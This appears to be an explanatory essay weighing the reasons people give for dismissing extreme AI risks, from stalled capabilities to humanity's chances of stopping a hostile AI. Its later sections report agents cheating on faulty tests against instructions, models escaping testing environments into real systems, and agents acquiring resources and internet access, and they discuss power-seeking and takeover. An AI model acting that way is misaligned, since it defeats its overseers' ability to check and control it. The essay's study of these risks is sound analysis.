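# Dismissing extreme AI risks as improbable: the reasons given, and how leaders should treat a small chance

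## What is being dismissed, and what a dismissal can mean

An extreme AI scenario is one in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a global scale. The idea is old. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that when Alan Turing wrote about machines escaping control, he pointed to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Some researchers think such a scenario is likely enough to plan for. Others judge it impossible, or so improbable that nobody should spend time on it. A minister or company board that hears this from a credible expert has to decide how to respond.

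The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had passed 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon criticised the companies' safety work as too weak for the competitive pressure around it, rather than fake, and said private companies should not be making this decision alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

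Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. On September 10, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus responded with a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, addressing the television host who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus (2026) told readers they need not worry about that particular scenario.

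These three statements contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Coxon reported what people at two companies believe, and Marcus largely accepts the report. Hubinger gave a personal probability for a period that ends in 2036. Marcus's full title denies an event by 2030. Someone could hold all three positions at once, and anyone who puts the chance at 10% also thinks it probably won't happen. (Marcus would surely reject Hubinger's figure too, since he calls such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". But the title alone doesn't get him there.)

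### The outcomes people run together

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Insiders also blur these categories. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which leaves open what else counts.

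People also mean different things by p(doom), the field's shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, so their numbers can't be compared directly. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put estimates of two different events next to each other: a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

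It helps to distinguish four outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent loss of control is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The loss is permanent only if regaining control is impossible, and people might survive it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* expects futures that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it.

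A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so it would not qualify.

Here, a "smaller disaster" means anything below that line. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents fall into this category, but so would an AI-assisted attack that killed fifty million people, so it is little reassurance to hear that something would be "only a smaller disaster".

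Any extinction that happens within five years is also a global catastrophe, so a global catastrophe must be at least as probable as a rapid extinction, and it may be far more probable. Even a good argument that AI could never hunt down the last human gives little reason to think that 800 million deaths are improbable.

The harm can also come about in two ways. One is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The other is misuse, where people use AI to do damage, for instance by building a biological weapon (Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse). Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with a will of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known agents.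 The objection that software has no desires, whatever its merits against misalignment, doesn't address misuse, where a person has the harmful aim.

### Four claims an extreme scenario needs

For an extreme AI scenario to happen, four things have to be true:

1. AI becomes powerful enough to do harm on that scale.
2. The AI has harmful aims, or people with harmful aims use it.
3. Nobody stops it in time.
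4. Humanity does not recover.

Recovery means something different for each outcome. It is impossible after extinction, and permanent loss of control rules it out by definition. Survivors of a global catastrophe may well rebuild, so in that case the claim means that people fail to limit the damage before a tenth of humanity is dead.

Worried researchers tell a story that mostly follows the same order. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed Coxon, gave a version in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). In his version, AI systems start training better versions of themselves, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They learn to reject human commands and gain control of drone swarms or robots. They may then decide that they can meet their objectives without humans. The account doesn't describe how eight billion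 people would die.

Marcus criticizes that gap. One long sentence in his post touches on all four claims. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He says they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be. He suggests that people could unplug them. Setting these points aside, he asks how motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every person, and says he has never seen that camp treat the question with sophistication.

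Other sceptics give different reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and some expect monitoring to catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

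A ground for dismissal is a reason offered for judging an extreme AI scenario impossible or highly improbable. The scenario needs all four claims, so a ground for dismissal has to be a reason to reject at least one of them, and rejecting one is enough if the reason is solid. The reason also has to apply to both routes. Mitchell's point, if right, rules out the misaligned superintelligence but doesn't reduce the risk from a human attacker.

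Much of the criticism of Coxon denies none of the four. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has long held that companies like Anthropic make gloomy claims to hype their models and shape regulation in their own favour. Axios reported that many saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing ahead of a stock-market listing. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof or specific examples. These are fair reasons to give a witness less weight, but they are not reasons to think that AI will stay weak or that somebody will stop it. The charge of self-interest is also weaker against Coxon, who left the industry and reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares.

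### Five meanings of "improbable"

Even when a sceptic names the claim that fails, the word "improbable" can mean five different things.

A dismissal can mean that the scenario is *impossible*. Under his September essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport posted a reader's comment saying of superintelligent machines that "they are not possible, by any definition". Someone who really means this sets the probability at zero and has no room to revise it when new evidence comes in. Most sceptics mean that the scenario is *very unlikely*, with a small probability that could change.

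A dismissal can mean *unlikely soon*. In *Two dire warnings*, his first reaction to Coxon, Marcus (2026) said he disagreed "around timing" and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon. This may be enough for someone whose decisions apply only until 2030, but it is much less useful to someone approving a twenty-year programme.

It can mean *unlikely to reach extinction*, where the speaker expects trouble, perhaps a lot of it, and thinks people will survive.

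A dismissal can also mean that the risk is *likely enough, but not worth attention*. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), says that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. One of his commenters believed both. He put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%, and added that even at 1% AI safety would be a poor use of effort, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist yet. This second claim is a judgement about what to do rather than about facts. It depends on what else the money could fund and how effective safety work is, so even complete knowledge of AI's capabilities wouldn't be enough to decide whether to accept it.

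One statement often carries several of these meanings, as Newport's essay shows. The title calls superintelligence a fairy tale, which suggests it is *impossible*. In the text, he admits ignorance about such machines: "We don't even know if they're possible". In the next sentence he says they are many key innovations away, which makes them *unlikely soon*. Later he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which is a claim about severity. He then calls for intervention against the companies, so summarizing the essay as "improbable, no action needed" would reverse his conclusion.

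Mitchell called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Very unlikely" means the probability is low, but "speculative" means the evidence is thin, which is a reason to distrust any probability estimate, including a low one. Mitchell also said that the topic takes the focus away from more important things, which is again a point about priorities.

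Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison doesn't include a figure, so if a listener puts nuclear war at 5% over some period, "a lot less" could mean one in two hundred or one in a million. Governments also work hard to prevent nuclear war, so a danger could be less likely than that and still deserve some work.

Sometimes the reader introduces the ambiguity. Marcus called Coxon's thread a "plausible" firsthand perspective on the thinking inside two labs. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall took him to mean that the danger is overstated in its timing but "not implausible". Marcus had used "plausible" about the labs' state of mind, not about extinction.

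### Tail probability, expected value and deep uncertainty

Three ideas from the study of risk come up constantly in these arguments, and a town on a river is enough to explain them.

A tail probability is the small probability of the most extreme outcomes. Suppose a river stays within its banks in most years, floods some cellars in a few, and wrecks the town centre in one year out of a hundred, on average. The 1% annual chance of the worst flood is the tail probability. A resident who predicts every January that the centre will be fine will nearly always be right, but that record is little help in judging whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%. A probability also means little without a stated period, because a 1% annual chance grows to about 26% over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰) if each year is independent of the last.

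Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the great flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 million, while the cost of the wet cellars is negligible. The expected loss is then 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million a year. A wall that reliably stops the flood is worth building at $1 million a year but not at $5 million. It is harder to say whether this arithmetic is still a good guide when the possible loss is human extinction.

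Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a new dam upstream has made the old flood records useless. One engineer says a great flood comes once in fifty years, another says once in five thousand, and they can't agree whether a $1 million flood wall would hold. The expected loss is $4 million a year by the first estimate and $40,000 by the second. The wall could be a bargain or a waste, and calculating more carefully won't settle which.

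AI looks a lot like the river after the dam. Hinton gives a probability himself, but he told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Marshall objected more rudely to people putting probabilities on things they have no framework for. He was criticizing the worried researchers, but his objection applies equally to anyone confident that the chance is close to zero. Events may not settle the question either. Another commenter on Chappell's essay pointed out that if the next ten years pass without superintelligence, people who had put its chance at 0.002%, 2% and even 60% could all go on thinking they had been right.

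### What to ask

A leader who hears that an extreme AI scenario is improbable should ask the speaker which outcome they mean, by what date, which of the four claims they think fails, and how sure they are.

Marcus's post answers the first three questions fairly well. The outcome is the death of every human, the date is 2030, and the claim he challenges most is that humanity would not survive. It is less clear how sure he is about anything beyond that. In 2025 he had written a post titled *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, prompted partly by Elon Musk's remark that he would like to be alive to see what AI does even if it turned out badly. So his dismissal of extinction by 2030 doesn't amount to a dismissal of AI risk in general. Hubinger's post gives an outcome, a date and a number, but doesn't explain how he arrived at the number.

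People tend to answer "How sure are you?" with an adjective. It's worth insisting on a figure, or at least a range, because someone can say "very unlikely" and mean one in twenty, while the person who has to act on it takes it to mean one in a million.

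## Checking the claim that AI will lack the power or the aims to do it

An extreme AI scenario depends on four claims. The first two, which concern the AI itself, are that it becomes powerful enough and that it has harmful aims or serves people who do. Against the first, sceptics mainly argue that current methods will stall, that AI won't improve itself explosively, and that institutions will adopt it slowly. Against the second, they argue that AI has no wants, that a very intelligent AI would respect human values, and that the arguments that AI would seek power are weak. Even a sound objection can fall well short of showing that the scenario is impossible, and several of these support only the conclusion that it would happen later.

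### Current methods will stall

Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, have gaps that more data can't fill. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he wrote that they do well where rough results are enough, but that reliable AI would also need explicit reasoning with symbols. Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns by predicting the next word won't reach human-level intelligence, because it never builds a model of the physical world that it could use to plan. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), warned against treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who likened this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

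If they are right, scores should rise quickly and then flatten on problems that resemble the training material, and stay low on problems that are new to the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of that. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the test came out that month, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

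By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so that figure isn't comparable with the other two. The standard score is a better guide to what a model can work out unaided, while the adapted score is a better indication of what a company, or an attacker with good engineers, could get the model to do.

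A rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months is close to the opposite of a stall. A sceptic can reply that companies may have practised on this kind of puzzle once the test was public. But whatever the benchmarks show, the argument for a stall concerns only *current methods*, and companies change their methods. They already train their models by trial and error on long tasks as well as on next-word prediction. LeCun could therefore be entirely right about next-word prediction, and the forecast of a stall could still be wrong.

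A better version of this claim is that AI improves quickly only where a computer can check the answer. Trial-and-error training needs a score for each attempt, and a program or a proof is much easier to score than a research idea. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between these verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. When Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

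Other studies found similar results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly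 failed to pick better questions.

(Some of these tests measure agreement with human experts, so a low score could mean that the model has different taste rather than worse taste. The rejected papers are harder to explain that way.)

This is evidence against a near-term takeover, which would be about as open-ended as a project can be. It is much weaker evidence against misuse. Success at breaking into a computer is easy to verify, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and a human attacker can supply the judgement that the AI lacks.

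The argument that AI progress is stalling therefore gives only weak support to the view that superintelligence will arrive later. Marcus himself presumes that machines will become superintelligent at some point. A delay is also less comforting than it sounds, because making such a system safe might take even longer than building it, as Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

### Self-improvement will not run away

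In many of the frightening scenarios, recursive self-improvement continues until AI is far beyond human understanding. Philosophers call this prediction the singularity hypothesis. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the most careful case against it. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes how fast it would improve after that.

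The hypothesis requires very fast growth for a long time. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most proponents assume faster, hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity by a finite date. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted infinitely many people by 2026, but population growth slowed.

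Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. This is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that research by machines differs too much from past research for history to set the starting probability.

Good ideas also become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry did much more research to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

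Economists who model explosive growth accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that progress can still speed up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. With a fixed staff of humans, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 18 and the third 27. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that each doubling of capability also doubles the effort they supply. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before, so the first three take 12 months, nine months and just under seven. If each doubling instead needed three times the effort of the last, the factor would be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and progress would slow down. Nobody knows whether effort would grow faster than difficulty in AI research as a whole.

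In theory, the accelerating series fits infinitely many doublings into four years (12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 months), but that can't happen because the later doublings would have to take seconds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each cycle of the loop quickly approaches zero. The same analysis also finds a neglected middle class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Growth of that kind would give a leader little reason for relief.

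Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Somebody still has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate power. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar case, calling the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". I think this is the strongest of the five reasons, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year.

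Thorstad adds that physics sets limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a circuit overheats if it takes too much energy. AI must have such limits too, but they don't have to be near the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

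The last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the units used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

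Thorstad's objections are stronger against two well-known arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when good ideas were easiest to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled AI's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and assumed that the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter. He based this assumption on chips having improved steadily under roughly constant effort, but that effort in fact rose eighteen-fold.

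More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. On eight AI research tasks, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to forty hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. A model that needs twenty hours to match what the expert reached in forty has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

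That seems to count against Thorstad, who had challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, ignoring how much computing the models used. Relative to the expert, those scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Over a year, the first trend means a sixteen-fold improvement and the second less than a twofold one. The models are reaching good results much sooner but improving on them more slowly. The tasks were also easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

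Thorstad says his arguments don't make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. They suggest that a sudden intelligence explosion, ending with machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, is unlikely. They are weaker against extreme AI scenarios in general, because a slower rise in intelligence could also end badly. He replies that people who argue for extreme risk without assuming an explosion have more to prove, because slower growth gives people time to react, and a less powerful AI has to do its damage by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion.

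### Institutions absorb AI slowly

The third argument about power leaves more room than the others for AI to transform society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society only after factories, offices and laws had adapted to them. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because people insist on testing there.

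This argument implies a long delay between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it does in the world. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so high benchmark scores don't refute their view.

If humanity lost control by gradually handing its power grids and armies to AI, slow adoption would delay the loss and give people time to notice. But humanity could also lose control in ways that don't depend on slow institutions adopting AI. AI companies are the quickest adopters of their own products, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports that agents already automate a large amount of the research inside leading laboratories. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026, the escapes didn't depend on any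 hospital or ministry buying the models. Criminals can also adopt a new model on the day it comes out and use it against slower institutions, such as a water company that takes a year to update its software.

Slow adoption therefore suggests that harm through the gradual route would come later, but we can conclude little from it about the other routes. Kapoor and colleagues don't use slow adoption to dismiss AI risks. They want a broad set of defences against them and call resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected of these defences.

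### AI is a tool without wants

Some sceptics argue that a chatbot, like a calculator, doesn't want anything. The best-known version of this argument is in the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end. Pinker argues that having this ability doesn't give anyone a particular end, such as domination. Evolution made humans both clever and ambitious, he says, but AI has no such history. He remains a sceptic in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, under the heading "Really? Really?"

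Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields Medal winner, used to rely on a similar argument. In an unpublished conversation recorded in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, Gowers mainly argued that AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and that it wasn't clear it had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now describes his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, which come to mind first and have well-known answers. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do.

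Gowers stopped treating one reason for dismissing extreme AI risks as sufficient, but he did not accept the opposite conclusion. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, and he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried to be.

The usual answer to the argument that AI has no wants is that its behaviour matters more than its inner life. A chess program has no desire to win, but it still protects its king and takes undefended pieces, and an opponent who plans as if it had no aims will lose. Customers will pay for an assistant that gets a job done without constant supervision, so companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and choose the steps themselves.

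If people built only tools, the view that AI is just a tool would support calling extreme AI risks unlikely, though not impossible. But people increasingly build AI systems that aren't just tools, so this argument gets weaker each year.

### A superintelligence would respect human values

Mitchell, who holds this view, gave some of the reasons for it in her 2021 paper. She argued that human intelligence is an integrated whole in which common sense, emotion and goals depend on each other, and that nothing in psychology suggests anyone can separate out a "pure" intelligence and give it an arbitrary goal. On this view, a machine that understood the world well enough to run it would also understand that people don't want it covered in factories.

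Her opponents accept that the AI would understand this but doubt that it would care. A skilled fraudster, for example, knows what the victim values and uses that knowledge to take the money. The opponents' position, called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the suggestion that greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning and so weaken the case for the thesis. But he adds the condition "given suitable moral motivation", and the two sides disagree about whether the AI would have that motivation.

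Mitchell's view has some merit. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up human ideas of decency from it. An AI that learned without human writing would be stranger. But people also write about revenge and conquest, and developers then train the models further to score well on tasks, which may push them toward other aims.

This argument supports calling extreme risks unlikely if AIs that understand what people want are reliably motivated to do it. Nobody has shown that they are, and in the cheating experiments below, many agents broke a rule they had been given in plain words.

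### The case for power-seeking is weak

Worried researchers don't need to suppose that anyone builds an AI to dominate the world. They argue that it could seek power as a means to something else, an idea called instrumental convergence. Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI has some final goal, which may be harmless, such as proving theorems.
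2. It makes plans and prefers those that serve the goal better.
3. For a great many goals, the same few things help: staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, and having more money, computing power and influence.
4. A capable planner will therefore tend to pursue these things, unless its goal or its training holds it back.
5. People can switch it off and they also use resources, so its plans may come into conflict with theirs.

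A toy example shows the mathematics behind step 3. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, being switched off. The right path leads to a room with three doors and a different outcome behind each. The agent's goal is to reach one of these four outcomes, each equally likely to be the goal. Going right is best for three of the four possible goals because it keeps more options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

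Thorstad criticises these results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). One difficulty is the gap between steps 3 and 4, and the further gap between step 4 and disaster. Money is useful for nearly every human goal, but most people don't rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to own everything. An AI might likewise seek a little more computing power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he also questions whether an AI would be able to cause an existential catastrophe. Experts increasingly agree that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one, so showing that an AI could misfire weapons or cause a financial crash isn't enough.

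In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the claim that training will probably produce an AI that schemes against its developers because most of the goals it could have would lead it to do so. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't work, since far more networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than learn the general pattern. Yet training regularly finds the ones that generalise, because it doesn't pick at random. The fork has the same weakness, since the figure of three in four depends on every goal being equally likely. If developers can train an agent to want the left-hand outcome, it will go left.

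Those who worry about extreme AI risks have answers to both objections. They reply to Thorstad that conscience, police and limited strength keep people from robbing banks, and that a very capable AI might lack a conscience and be little constrained by the other two. They reply to Belrose and Pope that training selects for whatever earns a high score, including cheating or hoarding resources if those score well, so the danger doesn't depend on an AI ending up with a random goal. Bensinger and colleagues go much further and hold that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". The objections seriously weaken the case for that confidence, but they don't refute the more modest worry that an AI might pursue such goals.

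In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Belrose and Pope, two of the best critics of the argument, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They seem to agree that they have shown a takeover to be unlikely, which is a long way from impossible.

### What cheating shows about aims

Researchers can't observe a superintelligence, but they can test what today's agents do when cheating is easier than doing the job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. It studies reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The programming exercises contained a faulty test. The instructions told agents not to get around it and allowed them to report it instead, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

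When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. In one team experiment, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred agents, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

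The models differed a great deal. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, found a similar spread across 25 scenarios of its own in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

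How often agents cheat also depends on the setting. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. The test covered one product in one repository, so it doesn't overturn Vaid's results, but it is a reason not to read 94% as the rate at which agents cheat in ordinary work. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 100 agents at Google DeepMind worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating.

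These results count against the more reassuring versions of the views about tools and values, because they show that an agent can break a clear rule it was given even when nobody wants it to. They also partly support Belrose and Pope. One model cheats in under 1% of runs and another in more than 60%, so cheating isn't a fixed property of AI, and developers can probably do a lot about it.

Gaming a faulty test is a long way from a takeover. The agent is trying to pass the task in front of it, which requires no plan beyond that task and gives it no lasting power. Low rates of misbehavior are also limited evidence, because a model that behaves well in 25 scenarios may behave differently when the stakes are higher or when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

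The incidents of summer 2026 come closer to what instrumental convergence predicts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The writers are campaigners, and their wording shows it. But seeking resources to finish an assigned task is the behaviour described in step 4, on a small scale and by systems far short of superintelligence. Anyone who still holds that AI will never seek power has to explain these cases, though someone who holds only that it is unlikely to seek enough power to threaten humanity does not yet have to.

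## Checking the claim that people would stop it or survive it

Some sceptics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a powerful AI could have terrible aims, or that a terrorist could get hold of one. They point out that humanity would still have to fail to stop it and then fail to survive it. These arguments tend to hold up longer than predictions about what AI can't do, because they depend less on the next model's test scores and more on how people and institutions behave, and on facts such as how many humans there are and how far apart they live.

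### People would get several chances to stop it

Swoboda and colleagues pieced together the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument from essays and interviews. It has three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it starts to look dangerous.
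3. Whenever people reach a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

If all three are true, people are able to prevent the disaster by deciding well at the checkpoints.

Pinker gave the shortest version when he imagined a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advised people not to build one. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, gave a longer one. AI runs on electricity, chips and cables that people supply. Before it could do without people, the mines, ships, power plants, chip factories and data centres would all have to run themselves, and robots are improving far more slowly than software. Each step in that direction would give people time to reconsider. Richards and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity, which it would need much as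 humans need the plants that produce their oxygen. (Humans do need plants, and have still cleared a great many forests.)

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would stop it. A system that plans and persuades far better than people could make money on the financial markets, talk people into helping it, and break into military networks. This argument is good if we assume a superintelligence, since a system better than people at nearly everything would also be better at getting past them. It is less convincing for the systems that companies might build on the way there. The later checkpoints might well stop an AI that is superb at breaking into computers but mediocre at judging people.

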